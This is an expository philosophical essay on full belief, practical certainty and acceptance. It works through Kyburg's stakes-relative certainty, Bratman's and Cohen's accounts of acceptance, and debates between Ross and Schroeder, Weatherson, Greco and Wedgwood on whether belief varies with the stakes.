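Kyburg says that this argument suggests the square but does not quite require it, and his caution seems justified. The same reasoning would make the conjunction of A, B and a third piece of evidence C practically certain, but that conjunction might have a probability of only e³. If the evidential level is 0.995, e³ is about 0.985, which is below the practical level of 0.99. The square is a convenient rule for people who use two pieces of evidence at a time.

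### "Wanna bet?"

If full belief is relative to a range of stakes, Levi and Morgenbesser's gamble no longer shows that nobody fully believes anything contingent, because it takes the person outside the range she had in mind. Kyburg observes that asking someone "Wanna bet?" often does the same in ordinary life.

Suppose you tell a friend that Arsenal won. She offers you a bet in which she pays you 1 dollar if they did and you pay her 500 dollars if they did not. She knows no more about the match than you do, so your credence stays at 0.99. But accepting the bet would lose you 4.01 dollars on average, so you decline. When you are considering a bet at 500 to 1, practical certainty requires a probability of about 0.998, so you no longer take Arsenal's win for granted, although you have learned nothing new about the match.

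Sometimes, though, an offer to bet is evidence. Kyburg imagines that "some shifty-eyed character sidles up to you" and offers two to one that Tweety can't fly. You would suspect that he knows something you don't. Suppose that a stranger offers you a bet on the match, and that strangers are 20 times as likely to make such offers when Arsenal failed to win as when they won. The odds of a win then fall from 99:1 to 99:20, and your credence falls to about 0.83. Only the stranger's offer gives you a reason to doubt the *Times*, even if your friend offers the same terms.

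The friend's offer changes what you fully believe without changing your credence, which is compatible with the standard view of credences. In *Stake-Invariant Belief*, Armendt (2007) quotes Ramsey's remark that a definite degree of belief implies a willingness to bet "at the same odds for any stake", and notes that decisions can depend on the stakes even if beliefs do not. Someone who wants to say that no belief varies with the stakes could therefore keep Kyburg's arithmetic and hold that only acceptance, in something like Bratman's sense, changes with the bet.

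Doyle (1994), in *Inference and Acceptance*, doubts that a context has a single level of practical certainty, since some conclusions matter more than others. Before a long drive, you might take it for granted that your brakes work and that a café on the way will be open. If the level is strict enough for the brakes, you need very good evidence to assume that the café will be open, but if it is only strict enough for the café, you can assume that the brakes work on rather poor evidence. Doyle would let a person decide separately about each claim, so two claims could be equally probable and only one worth accepting.

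Kyburg's definition allows this, because it concerns the risk and gain of relying on a particular claim. But if each claim had its own level, you would no longer have one practical corpus to reason from. You would have to work out which level applied to a conclusion that depended on both the brakes and the café.

### Refusing a bet without believing

Kyburg allows that a person may not believe a claim S and yet be unwilling to bet against it in any circumstance she has in view. He regards this position as familiar and thinks changing the stakes resolves it. If she narrows the range of odds from 99 to 1 to about 49 to 1, the required probability falls from 0.99 to 0.99², or about 0.98, and she should accept S. If someone seriously offers her longer odds, she can calculate the bet's expected value in the usual way.

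Lottie is in much the same position. If she has no bet beyond 99 to 1 in view, she will never bet against her ticket losing, though she doesn't believe that it will lose. The account does explain why she keeps the ticket. Throwing it away would save her trouble worth perhaps a cent and could lose her a prize of perhaps 5,000 dollars. At that ratio, 500,000 to 1, even a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose is too low to justify throwing it away. But when the stakes are lower, Kyburg's rule requires her to believe that the ticket will lose, and Williamson's point was that she can reasonably decline to. The rule also applies regardless of the kind of evidence a person has. With no stakes beyond 3 to 1 in view, it would be practically certain that the Blue Bus Company's bus hit the woman's car, merely because the company runs 80 percent of the blue buses.

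A person may also refuse a bet out of ignorance. Kyburg represents probabilities as intervals, because we usually know frequencies only roughly. Suppose you have heard about the match only from a stranger, and the probability of an Arsenal win on your evidence is between 0.6 and 1. No odds would then clearly favour betting against Arsenal. But the win would not be practically certain, because that requires the lower end of the interval to be high enough, and 0.6 is well below 0.99.

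Conduct can also be a poor guide to belief when someone takes a precaution. Price describes someone who lends a valuable book and says he is quite sure that the borrower will return it, but still writes his name in it. Price uses the case to illustrate how people's actions may reveal doubts that they don't express. On Kyburg's account, the lender may be perfectly sincere. Not writing his name would save a few seconds, worth perhaps ten cents, and might cost him a 50-dollar book. This ratio of 500 to 1 exceeds 99 to 1, so he can fully believe relative to 99/1 that the book will come back and still take the precaution.

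Price also recalls an Oxford teacher who bet on a horse because its name was Aristotle, without believing that it would win. Kyburg has a reply to this sort of case. Someone who bets on an outcome acts as if it had a certain chance of happening, which is different from acting as if it will happen. (The teacher doesn't seem to have given much thought to the horse's chances either.)

The more serious problem is that two people can make the same choices for different reasons. Suppose one person takes it that Arsenal won and acts accordingly, while another has a credence of 0.995 that they won and makes all her choices by calculating expected value. When a choice depends only on whether Arsenal won, and the stakes stay below 99 to 1, the two will choose alike. Both are therefore full believers under Kyburg's definition, which depends only on how people act. But if Arsenal lost, the second person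 could fairly say that she took no stand on the result. Kyburg wanted full belief to be a state in which a person can turn out to have been wrong, and his definition does not ensure this.

### Small chances of disaster

If a claim is practically certain, its negation is practically impossible. When the practical level is 0.99, Kyburg therefore counts the expected value of a prize with a probability below 0.01 as exactly zero, however large the prize.

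He uses this to explain why nobody will pay much to play the Petersburg game. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and you receive 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 1 dollar to the expected value, and there are infinitely many, so in theory the game is worth more than any finite sum. But if you ignore every ending with a probability below 0.01, only the first six remain, and the game is worth 6 dollars.

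Kyburg treats disasters the same way. At the same level, a disaster with a probability below 0.01 has an expected loss of zero, "however dreadful the disaster". This is much harder to accept. Suppose you have a 0.005 chance of losing a million dollars and could remove the risk for 100 dollars. The expected loss is 5,000 dollars, so you should pay. But if you count that loss as zero, you won't pay.

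The rule does no harm in the cases it was made for. If a single risk has a probability below 0.01, and ignoring it could lose you at most 99 times what it would save you, you do better on average to ignore it. But keeping the 100 dollars risks a net loss of 999,900 dollars, which is 9,999 times the saving and far above that limit. Kyburg says the thought of a horrible disaster *may* lead a person to widen the range of stakes she considers. It seems better to say she must widen it whenever she could prevent the disaster cheaply.

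Widening the range raises the standard for accepting a claim. At 9,999 to 1, evidence has to reach a level of 0.99995, and few claims about the world are that secure. Kyburg points out that someone who demands such a high standard can accept very little. She may be right to demand it when deciding whether to pay the 100 dollars, but she could hardly plan an ordinary day that way.

Small risks can also add up while the stakes stay within the range. Suppose a 1-dollar precaution would protect you against ten independent mishaps, each with a probability of 0.009 and a cost of 50 dollars. You can count each mishap as practically impossible, which makes the precaution look like a waste of a dollar even though the expected loss from all ten is 4.50 dollars. The probability that none of them will happen is only about 0.91, which is too low for you to take that for granted under Kyburg's own rule.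 To notice this, you have to consider the mishaps together, including the ones you have already dismissed.

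## Can one accept a claim for one purpose and not for another?

When your friend offered you a bet at 500 to 1, you stopped taking Arsenal's win for granted, though you were no less confident of it. Kyburg explains this by the stakes ratio. Bratman thinks people have other practical reasons for taking a claim as given in one setting but not another. Some of these reasons can lead a sensible person to rely on a claim she thinks is probably false.

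### Plans and their premises

Bratman starts from how people plan. They have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with other people and with themselves at other times, so they settle on plans in advance and leave the details until later. You might decide in June to have your house altered in the autumn without deciding who will do the plumbing. The plan then gives you a problem to solve, because it will fail unless you find a plumber. It also rules out some solutions, such as a plumber who you believe will be abroad until Christmas.

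In a passage that Lennertz (2025) quotes in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Bratman says that your beliefs supply the premises for this kind of reasoning by default. But you can adjust the premises for a particular decision by adding a claim you don't believe or setting aside one you do. To accept a claim in a context is to have it among the adjusted premises, so you also accept any relevant belief you haven't set aside.

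Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* quotes a case from Bratman in which a homeowner has to decide whether to do a building project all at once or in two parts. Each subcontractor can give her only a range of possible costs. To be careful, she takes it for granted that every bill will be at the top of its range, and asks whether she could afford that. But if you offered her a bet on the actual total, with the closer guess winning, she would reason differently.

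Suppose that a carpenter, a plumber and an electrician each estimate between £8,000 and £12,000, and that she has £33,000. For planning, she takes the total to be £36,000, so she splits the project. For the bet, she might guess £30,000. If she thinks that each of the three has a 1 in 10 chance of charging the full £12,000, independently of the others, her credence that all three will do so is 0.001. That is too low to meet any threshold for belief or to satisfy Kyburg's rule. Yet she seems quite reasonable, because guessing too high would delay some of the work needlessly, while guessing too low would leave her out of money halfway through.

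Bratman describes five kinds of practical pressure, including the unequal consequences of different errors and the need to keep reasoning simple. In a case from Lennertz that illustrates the need for simplicity, Zelda's views about tipping are so complicated that her sums keep alternating between $45 and $55. Her parking meter is running out, so she accepts that the tip is $50, though she knows that figure is wrong, and tells each of the five people at the table to add $10.

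People may also accept a claim because they need to cooperate with others, or because of what they owe a particular person. Suppose a close friend is accused of a terrible crime. The evidence against him is strong, but he insists that he is innocent. Bratman thinks loyalty might make it reasonable to take his innocence for granted when you plan a dinner party, and so to invite him. But friendship would not be a reason to take it for granted if you were on the jury.

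The last kind of pressure comes from planning itself. A soldier writes in a letter one morning that he doubts he will live through the day. He then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be alive to carry it out, because he could hardly plan the day otherwise.

### How acceptance differs from belief

Bratman contrasts belief and acceptance in four ways. Belief aims at truth, so only evidence can properly shape it. The homeowner's fear of debt isn't evidence of what plumbers charge, so it gives her no reason to believe that the bill will be £12,000, though it does give her a reason to accept this. People also can't normally believe something just by choosing to. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, remarks that no sum of money could get him to believe at will that his trousers are on fire. But the homeowner can decide which figure to use.

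Belief also stays the same from one context to another. As Engel points out in *Believing and Accepting*, someone who believed on Monday that Paris is polluted and did not believe it on Tuesday would have changed her mind. Acceptance can vary without a change of mind. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter describes a lawyer who accepts in the courtroom, but not at brunch with her friends, that her client is innocent.

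Bratman also holds that, ideally, you should be able to combine all your beliefs into a single view, although the historian's 300 claims show how hard that can be. But you don't have to combine what you accept in different contexts. The homeowner takes the total to be £36,000 when she plans and £30,000 when she bets, and there would be no point in asking her to reconcile the two.

### Supposing and pretending

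Choosing a premise for practical reasons is different from supposing or pretending that it is true. According to Dellsén's *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, to accept a claim a person needs a policy of treating it as true whenever she decides what to do or think in the context. A supposition need not guide any decision. The homeowner could suppose out of curiosity that every bill will be at the bottom of its range, work out how much she would have left, and go on planning with the higher figures. Mathematicians often suppose a claim only to show that it is false.

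Someone who is pretending may act on a claim in front of others while planning on something else. If the homeowner budgets for £12,000 but tells the plumber she is counting on a bill of £8,000, hoping to bring the price down, she accepts the £12,000 figure and is only pretending to accept the £8,000 one.

Accepting a claim is harder to distinguish from adopting it as a working hypothesis. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston imagines a defensive captain in American football who must position his players before he knows what the other side will do. The captain thinks a run through the middle is most likely and prepares for it. Alston says the captain could accept that the other side will do this or merely assume it in order to act, and that accepting it is a more positive attitude. Bratman's definition seems to cover both, since the captain bases his plan on the claim either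 way.

People can choose what to accept, but not every choice is reasonable. Lennertz suggests that accepting a claim is reasonable if it helps an inquiry succeed, whether the inquiry is about what is true or what to do. By that standard, engineers can reasonably accept Newton's mechanics, but not the claim that there is no gravity.

### Cohen's version

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar but not identical distinction at about the same time. For Cohen, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel it true when the subject comes up, whether or not one is willing to act or reason accordingly. To accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not one feels it true.

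On this account, when you read in the *Times* that Arsenal won, you come to feel that they won, which is belief, and you start to use the result in working out the league table, which is acceptance. Williamson counts using a claim in this way as a mark of belief. So does Alston, who thinks that belief disposes people to use the claim as a premise and to be surprised if it turns out to be false, among other things. But Alston agrees with Cohen that the feeling is the main difference between believing and accepting. For example, a philosopher might survey the arguments about free will, decide which position the arguments best support, and then announce and defend that position without ever feeling sure of it.

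Engel admits to not quite understanding what this feeling is, and points out that many beliefs never come to mind. You may have believed for years that Hong Kong is smaller than Mexico City without ever thinking about it. Cohen can reply that he defines belief as a disposition, and that you would have felt this to be true if anyone had raised it.

Cohen and Bratman also differ on how to describe people who rely on what they believe. Soter explains that for Cohen, a person accepts every premise she uses, whether or not she believes it. Bratman treats belief as the default, so only departures from it need explaining. Soter follows Bratman and argues that departing from a belief takes effort. For example, a father who believes that his child is lying about something important may decide to accept what the child says. He then has to notice each point at which his belief would affect what he thinks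 or does, and prevent it from doing so. He still believes the child is lying, and he may fall back on that belief when he is distracted. If he never slips, he will behave just like a father who believes the child, but with an effort that the other father doesn't need to make.

### Should the claims one accepts be consistent?

The preface paradox seemed to force a choice between two rules, that rational belief requires high credence and that it is closed under conjunction. Dellsén proposes to keep both by applying the first to belief and the second to acceptance. Belief still requires high credence, but a person's beliefs need not be consistent or closed under logic. Only the claims she accepts in order to understand a particular subject must be both.

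Dellsén argues for this from how explanations work. If the premises of an explanation contradict one another, at least one of them is false, so the explanation can't be correct. If a critic shows that an author's claims together imply something absurd, the author can't reply that she stands by each claim but not by what follows from them. On the threshold view, she sometimes could, since the small risks of error in each claim add up.

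In Dellsén's version of the story, the historian's 300 claims are about European emigration to North America. When she explains why so many of the early emigrants were Irish, she treats all these claims as given, and she must be ready to use any of them together. If two of them turn out to conflict, she has to give up at least one.

In her preface, she writes that the book must contain a mistake. This contradicts the 300 claims taken together. But it is a claim about her book and her own fallibility, and she doesn't use it to explain anything about emigration, so it need not be consistent with the claims she does use. She also doesn't have to believe that her book is free of error, and her credence in that can stay at about 0.05.

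Dellsén's proposal also spares her some ridiculous conclusions that David Christensen drew from the view that beliefs must be closed. Suppose she believes that anyone who writes a faultless book will soon win a large prize, and that she would spend the money on a sports car. If her beliefs must be closed, she has to believe that she will soon be driving one. If the rule covers only what she accepts in order to understand emigration, the conclusion doesn't follow, because she uses no premises about prizes for that purpose.

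Cohen can't solve the paradox in this way, because he holds that consistency and closure govern acceptance in every context. He therefore has to say that the historian can't rationally admit to a mistake in her preface. This consequence seems unacceptable, since the admission is honest and very probably true.

Dellsén's solution depends on keeping the two subjects apart, which isn't always possible. Physicists use quantum mechanics to explain the light that hydrogen atoms emit and general relativity to explain how black holes form, although the two theories conflict. They can tolerate the conflict as long as no explanation needs both theories. But some phenomena seem to need both, which is a reason to look for a single theory to replace the two. The historian would have a similar problem if she relied on her book for all the facts in an essay on why histories of emigration, including her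 own, contain mistakes.

Dellsén applies the rule only to understanding, leaves open whether it covers other kinds of acceptance, and thinks practical decisions should rest on credences alone. But the homeowner's planning seems to need closure too. If she took it as given that each of the three bills would be £12,000, but not that the total would be £36,000, her assumptions would be useless. She can safely combine them, unlike assumptions about a weekend's football results, because each one makes her plan more cautious.

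### Could belief do the work instead?

Engel accepts most of these contrasts but thinks that Bratman and Cohen make acceptance too independent of belief. If you think that rain is likely, you might accept that it will rain and take an umbrella. But if you believed that it would stay dry, accepting that it would rain would be a little mad, like Schopenhauer's habit of always sitting near the door in case of fire. Even the lawyer, according to Engel, needs to accept that her client is innocent only because she believes that he is not. The homeowner's acceptance also depends on her credences, since she chooses her figure by considering how likely various costs are.

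These points show that people decide what to accept based on what they believe, but not that they must believe the claim they accept. The lawyer accepts a claim but clearly doesn't believe it.

Paglieri goes further and argues that Bratman's cases don't require a separate attitude, because beliefs and goals already explain them. The homeowner believes that the highest bills are unlikely but possible and would get her into serious trouble, which she wants to avoid. You have the same beliefs about your friend's guilt as a host and as a juror, but as a host you want to be loyal and as a juror you want to reach a true verdict. The soldier wants to do his duty and thinks that giving in to despair would keep him from doing it.

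This explains why these people make the choices they do, but not how they reason. Another homeowner with the same beliefs and goals might estimate the probability of every possible total and weigh it against the trouble a shortfall would cause. She might also decide to split the project, but without using £36,000 as a premise. It is useful to have a word for the first homeowner's use of that figure as a premise.

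Paglieri keeps the word "accept" for a conditional disposition. On this account, to accept a claim is to be ready to act on it if certain conditions hold, whereas to believe it is to be ready to act on it no matter what. This makes people who accept things look less erratic, because when you move from the dinner party to the jury, your disposition stays the same and only the conditions change. But the account sets too high a standard for belief. Levi and Morgenbesser's gamble counts against it just as it did against Braithwaite's definition, since the account implies that sane people only accept that Vienna is in Austria and don't believe it.

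### How an acceptance ends

An acceptance can end because its context closes. Once the trial is over, the lawyer no longer has to take her client's innocence as given. It can also end because the person's purpose changes, as when the homeowner turns from planning to betting and drops the highest figures. Neither of them has learned anything about the crime or the cost of building work. (The father who slips back into suspicion when he is distracted hasn't learned anything either.)

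Or new evidence may bear on the reason for accepting the claim. Suppose the plumber offers the homeowner a fixed price of £9,000. She had been planning on £12,000 because she didn't know what the bill would be and couldn't afford to guess too low. Now she knows, so she has changed her mind about the world. The highest possible total is now £33,000, exactly what she has, so she can do the whole project at once.

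The evidence need not be about the claim she accepted. If an aunt left her £20,000, she could afford even the highest bills and would no longer have a reason to assume them. She would have changed her mind about how much money she has, but not about what the plumber will charge.

You can often tell these endings apart by asking what the person would do if the old context came back. If a higher court ordered a new trial, the lawyer would take her client's innocence as given again. Once the bet is over, the homeowner will use £36,000 in her plans again, unless the plumber has fixed his price in the meantime. If your friend withdraws her bet at 500 to 1, you can go back to your league table and take Arsenal's win for granted. But if you have read in the *Guardian* that the match was a draw, you will still have to take that report into account when you return to the table.

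## Does a belief come and go as the stakes change?

When your friend offers her bet at 500 to 1 and then withdraws it, you may stop believing that Arsenal won and then believe it again, or you may believe it throughout but briefly decline to rely on it. Ross and Schroeder illustrate the dispute with two cases about lunch.

Hannah puts three sandwiches in the refrigerator and tells Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. Sarah's friend Almira, who has no allergies, arrives and asks for almond butter. Sarah points to the sandwich on the right and says that it is almond butter. In a second version, the guest is Sarah's nephew Algernon, who would die if he ate peanut butter and slightly prefers almond butter to tuna. Sarah can recognise tuna by looking, but she can't tell the other two sandwiches apart, so she gives him the tuna.

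Her evidence is the same in both cases. Yet many people would say that she knows which sandwich is almond butter when Almira asks for it, and that she doesn't know when Algernon is at the table. To explain this, Ross and Schroeder assume for the sake of argument that you don't know something if you can't rationally act as if it were true. Acting as if it were true means doing what would be best if it were. Suppose that Sarah's credence in what Hannah told her is 0.99, and that she thinks Algernon's death would be a million times as bad as his missing the almond butter. The stakes ratio is then a million to 1 and her odds are only 99 to 1, so she can't rationally hand him the sandwich on the right. It is harder to say what has happened to her belief.

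### Enough confidence to act on

Dorit Ganson, Brian Weatherson in a 2005 paper and, on a natural reading, Fantl and McGrath all hold roughly that to believe a claim is to have enough credence in it to make it rational to act as if it were true in the choices that matter. On this threshold view, the stakes set the threshold. Sarah's credence stays at 0.99, which is enough for belief when she serves Almira but not when she serves Algernon. The view is attractive because the stakes can affect what she believes and knows without affecting how confident she should be, which seems to depend only on the evidence.

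But much smaller things than a fatal allergy can move this threshold. Suppose Sarah is having lunch alone, and she prefers almond butter to tuna by one unit and tuna to peanut butter by one unit. Taking the sandwich on the right instead of the tuna gains her 0.98 units on average, so she counts as believing that it is almond butter. Now suppose her taste changes, and she prefers almond butter to tuna by less than 1/99 of a unit. The 1% chance of peanut butter then makes the tuna the better choice. On this view, she has stopped believing that the sandwich on the right is almond butter merely because she likes almond butter less.

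Ross and Schroeder think a belief should not come and go just because the stakes change. They propose a principle called *Stability*: a fully rational person does not change her beliefs purely because her preferences or other credences change, unless that change is evidence about the matter. Under Stability, you may stop believing that Arsenal won if a stranger's offer to bet is evidence that they didn't, but not if a friend offers the same terms and the offer isn't evidence.

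The view also has trouble with claims that make no difference to anything a person will do. Ross and Schroeder's example is the claim that when Salvador Dalí painted *The Persistence of Memory*, his mustache was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long when she met Mark Antony. Any credence in this, even zero, is high enough for you to act on, because you will never have to act on it. So you would count as believing both the claim and its negation. Weatherson's 2005 version avoided this result by also requiring a credence above 0.5. But Weatherson (2024) concedes in *Belief* that the 2005 version implies that someone idly watching the ripples on a stream believes the next die he rolls will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, although he knows the chance is only two in three.

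### Two ways of choosing a train

Ross and Schroeder start instead from how people reason. In their example, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD to a store on Canal Street. The express costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping Canal Street, which would mean a $5 fine. He works out that the Broadway train would cost him either $2 or $7, an average of $4.50, and he takes the express.

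In reasoning this way, Renzo takes for granted that the scanner at the station will accept his ticket. He could have allowed for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would reject the ticket and he would have to buy another.

| What Renzo allows for | Average cost of the Broadway train | Average cost of the express |
|---|---|---|
| The train may skip Canal Street | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| The train may skip Canal Street, and the scanner may reject his ticket | $4.5002 | $3.0003 |

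With either calculation he takes the express, which is what would be best if the scanner were sure to accept his ticket. In the shorter calculation he treats it as true that the scanner will accept it, while in the longer one he treats this only as extremely probable and allows for the possibility that it won't. A person could reason in the longer way all her life and still have credences high enough to act on. Julia Staffel, whom Weatherson quotes, says that someone who relies on a belief has ruled out that it is false, unlike someone who reasons with a high credence.

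Even the longer calculation leaves out a lot. Renzo might be mugged, the fare might have gone up, or the train might stop at Canal Street but get there too late. If he considered everything that could go wrong, the store would close before he had decided. He also can't always work out beforehand which possibilities are safe to ignore, because in doing so he would again have to ignore some possibilities or consider them all.

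Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true. These must be defaults that a person overrides when she clearly sees how bad a mistake would be, since otherwise Sarah would hand Algernon the sandwich on the right. According to the *reasoning-disposition account*, believing a claim consists at least partly in having such a default disposition to treat it as true. So with Algernon at the table, Sarah still believes that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, but she doesn't rely on that belief.

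The account also gives her a reason to keep the belief. Beliefs save effort, and keeping this one while watching for danger takes less work than giving it up whenever it becomes dangerous and forming it again for the next guest without allergies. Ross and Schroeder grant that this argument applies to creatures with limited minds like ours, and that other kinds of thinkers might have no reason to keep their beliefs stable.

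They can still say that Sarah doesn't know which sandwich is which when Algernon visits. They distinguish having a belief from actively holding it in mind, and suggest that knowledge requires enough justification to actively hold the belief in mind. Sarah may still have the belief, but she would not be justified in actively holding it in mind while she chooses Algernon's lunch, because that would dispose her to give him the wrong sandwich if Hannah made a mistake. This position is delicate because Sarah's belief is true and as well supported as before, yet it has stopped being knowledge. Anyone who finds that hard to accept could reject the principle that links knowledge to action and keep the account of belief.

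### Certain, but only in a context

Roger Clarke agrees that what a person believes can vary with the context, but thinks that her credences vary too. In *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)*, he argues that believing something is having a credence of 1 in it, and that credences depend partly on which possibilities the person is taking seriously. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), an exchange with Staffel, he says that belief is a special case of credence, as a circle is a special case of an ellipse. He also argues, in *Assertion, belief, and context* (2018), that the same state of mind may amount to a belief in one context and not in another.

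People who identify belief with certainty usually have to admit that we believe almost nothing. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* rejects Clarke's approach but presents it as a way to avoid that consequence, because the approach makes a credence of 1 quite common. When Sarah serves Almira, she doesn't consider that Hannah may have mixed up the sandwiches, so her credence that the sandwich on the right is almond butter is 1. When she serves Algernon, she does consider that possibility, and her credence is lower.

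Greco argues for this kind of view in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability*. A person's beliefs first narrow the possibilities to a number she can handle, and she then divides her credence among them. Whatever is true in all of them gets a credence of 1. In Renzo's shorter calculation, two possibilities are left, that the train stops at Canal Street and that it doesn't, and each gets 0.5. The scanner accepts his ticket in both, so he gives that a credence of 1.

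Greco thinks the alternative defeats the purpose of having beliefs. Suppose a friend tells you that a party starts at 8 and you take her word for it. Later you remember that it is a surprise party, so being late would spoil it, and you check the invitation. Greco would say that your credence in an 8 o'clock start was 1 and fell when being late began to matter. Someone who denies that it was ever 1 has to say that you were keeping track all along of the chance that your friend was mistaken and the chance that you misheard her. But if ignoring those possibilities was supposed to save you work, it is odd that you kept assigning credences to them and updating them.

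This is a good objection to the view that people have a full set of credences underneath their beliefs, but it is less damaging if the credences can be few and rough. Sarah only needs a general sense that what people say about sandwiches is not reliable enough to risk a life on. She can have that without separate credences about whether Hannah confused left and right and whether somebody has since moved the plates.

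Greco also compares a person's beliefs with what a group takes for granted in conversation. Huey, Dewey and Louie are playing a board game and assume that a die always lands on one of its six faces. Scrooge offers them a bet in which he pays each of them a nickel if it does, but they owe him their savings and half of everything they ever earn if it balances on an edge. Huey says that it might balance on an edge, and they stop assuming that it will land on a face, although they have learned nothing new about dice. The comparison is apt, but what a group takes for granted is closer to acceptance, in Bratman's sense, than to belief, since Huey could have believed throughout that the die would land on a face.

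There is a further difficulty. If Sarah's credence that the sandwich on the right is almond butter really is 1, she sees no risk in giving it to anybody, and it is unclear why Algernon's arrival should make her think again. (How a credence of 1 can come down at all is a problem of its own.)

### Theoretical and practical credences

In *Outright Belief*, Wedgwood uses this difficulty to argue that people have two sets of credences. *Theoretical* credences reflect how well the evidence supports each claim. A person bases her decisions on her *practical* credences, which may differ from one decision to another. On this view, to believe a claim outright is to be stably disposed to have a practical credence of 1 in it "for at least all normal practical purposes".

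Wedgwood's distinction between practical and theoretical credence lets you treat a claim as certain without contradicting yourself. Suppose you believe A but have a credence of only 0.9 in it. If A is true, B has a probability of 0.99, and if A is false, so is B. Wedgwood can say that your practical credence in B is 0.99, because you are taking A as given, and your theoretical credence is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, because you aren't sure of A.

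Wedgwood's own example is a gamble like Levi and Morgenbesser's, in which you win $1 if Dublin is the capital of Ireland and lose your life if it is not. You refuse, and you might naturally explain that you definitely believe Dublin is the capital but aren't confident enough of it for a bet like that. On his account, this explanation is right. Deciding about the bet is not a normal purpose, so a practical credence below 1 on this occasion doesn't count against the belief. You were careful because your theoretical credence was below 1 all along.

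Wedgwood also describes how the stakes should affect practical credences. A person wants to be confident of what is true and to avoid being confident of what is false, and the stakes determine how she balances these aims. Let f be a penalty that grows with the distance between her credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If her theoretical credence is c, she should choose the practical credence x that makes the expected penalty as small as possible:

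$$c\,f(1-x) + (1-c)\,f(x)$$

If the penalty is the square of the distance, the best practical credence equals the theoretical one. If it is the cube, the best practical credence is more cautious, and a theoretical credence of 0.99 gives a practical one of about 0.91. Wedgwood suggests that most decisions call for a penalty that favours boldness, such as the distance raised to the power 1.1. A theoretical credence of 0.99 then gives a practical one only about 1 part in 10²⁰ below 1.

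If the penalty is the distance raised to any power above 1, the best practical credence still falls short of 1, whereas Wedgwood's definition of belief requires exactly 1. Other penalties can meet this requirement. If the penalty is d + 49d², where d is the distance, the best practical credence is exactly 1 whenever the theoretical odds are at least 99 to 1. That matches Kyburg's practical certainty at 99 to 1. Wedgwood requires the penalty to grow faster as the distance increases, and under any such penalty a person never has a practical credence of 1 in a claim she thinks no more likely than not. So the homeowner who plans on the highest possible bills accepts that figure without believing it.

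Greco is not sure what purpose theoretical credences would serve if they play no part in deciding what to do. But on Wedgwood's account, they determine which practical credences a person should use. Greco's worry about the amount of work is harder to answer, though Wedgwood does allow theoretical credences to have gaps. For example, someone choosing between the bus and the train from London to Oxford may compare light traffic with heavy traffic and have no attitude towards the possibility that the bus will crash.

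### Would you bet your life on steel?

Ross and Schroeder test these views with the example of Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam but would not bet her life on it to win a penny. If believing something means being confident enough to act on it, Stella stops believing that steel is stronger as soon as someone offers her the bet. Ross and Schroeder find this very hard to accept.

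Weatherson replies that it is even harder to accept that Stella still believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. She believes that if steel is stronger, taking the bet will win her a penny and lose her nothing. If she also believes that steel is stronger, she should conclude, on reflection, that the bet will do so. She would like a penny, yet she turns the bet down. So either she fails to draw an obvious conclusion from two of her beliefs, or she refuses what she believes is free money. Weatherson thinks it better to say that, for the moment, she doesn't believe that steel is stronger.

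He has changed his account of belief since 2005, partly because of Ross and Schroeder's criticisms. He now requires that there be some possible choice in which the person would take the claim as given. Nobody would take a claim about a die roll as given when its chance is only two in three, so under the new account the man by the stream does not have a belief about his next roll. The person must also be disposed to give the same answer, for the same reasons, to any question she is currently interested in, whether or not she is told to assume the claim. Stella would say no if asked whether to take the bet, but yes if told to assume that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. Because her answers differ, she lacks the belief while she is considering the bet. If she were only wondering what to build a bridge from, her answers would be the same.

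Weatherson does not think that everyone's beliefs change in this way. He imagines Stubbie, who takes ordinary knowledge for granted however much is at stake and goes hiking with a street directory meant for drivers. Stubbie is irrational, but he keeps his beliefs. Weatherson is therefore confident that the stakes affect what a person *should* believe, but much less confident that they help determine what normal people do believe.

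The argument about Stella assumes that if she believes she will gain a penny at no cost, and wants the penny, she will take the bet. Ross and Schroeder have a reasonable answer. On their account, a belief only disposes her to take the bet by default, and the thought of dying overrides the default. Likewise, a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if you drop the box. Still, it would be absurd for Stella to say "I'll win a penny and lose nothing, but no thanks". It sounds much better for her to say that of course steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she isn't going to bet her life on it. Perhaps the first remark sounds worse because it answers the question she is deciding, so by making it she would already be relying on the belief.

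Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, offers an explanation of why people are drawn to both descriptions of such cases. She compares saying what someone believes to saying that it is three o'clock when it is two minutes to three, which is usually close enough. Suppose that Smith and Brown both believe that Jones earns exactly $149,682 a year. Smith is advising some Girl Scouts on whether Jones can afford their cookies, and you could truly say that he believes Jones makes $150,000. Brown is doing Jones's taxes, and you could truly say that he doesn't believe this, even though he and Smith agree completely about the salary. If Smith took over the taxes, it would be misleading to say that doing them had made him stop believing that Jones makes $150,000.

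Moss applies this to an example of Weatherson's in which a mother says that a salad has no nuts. When her partner suggests packing it for their child's preschool, where another child might have an allergy, she wants to check. According to Moss, the mother was confident enough all along to answer a casual question about the salad, but not to pack it. In one sense she no longer believes that it is free of nuts, but she hasn't changed her mind about anything, and the same is true of Stella.

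This is a good account of what people say. But on Moss's view, only the person's confidence stays the same as the stakes change, and confidence doesn't distinguish the two ways Renzo might choose his train. He could be equally sure of the scanner in both cases and still take it for granted in only one.

### What lasts from one guest to the next

Suppose Almira comes at noon, Algernon at one and another friend without allergies at two. Sarah relies on Hannah's word at noon, sets it aside at one and relies on it again at two, without asking Hannah anything more. Weatherson expects this. He observes that such changes are easy to reverse and predict, and that people hardly notice them. He takes this as a sign that the change in a person's interests is itself a change in what she believes, not merely the cause of one.

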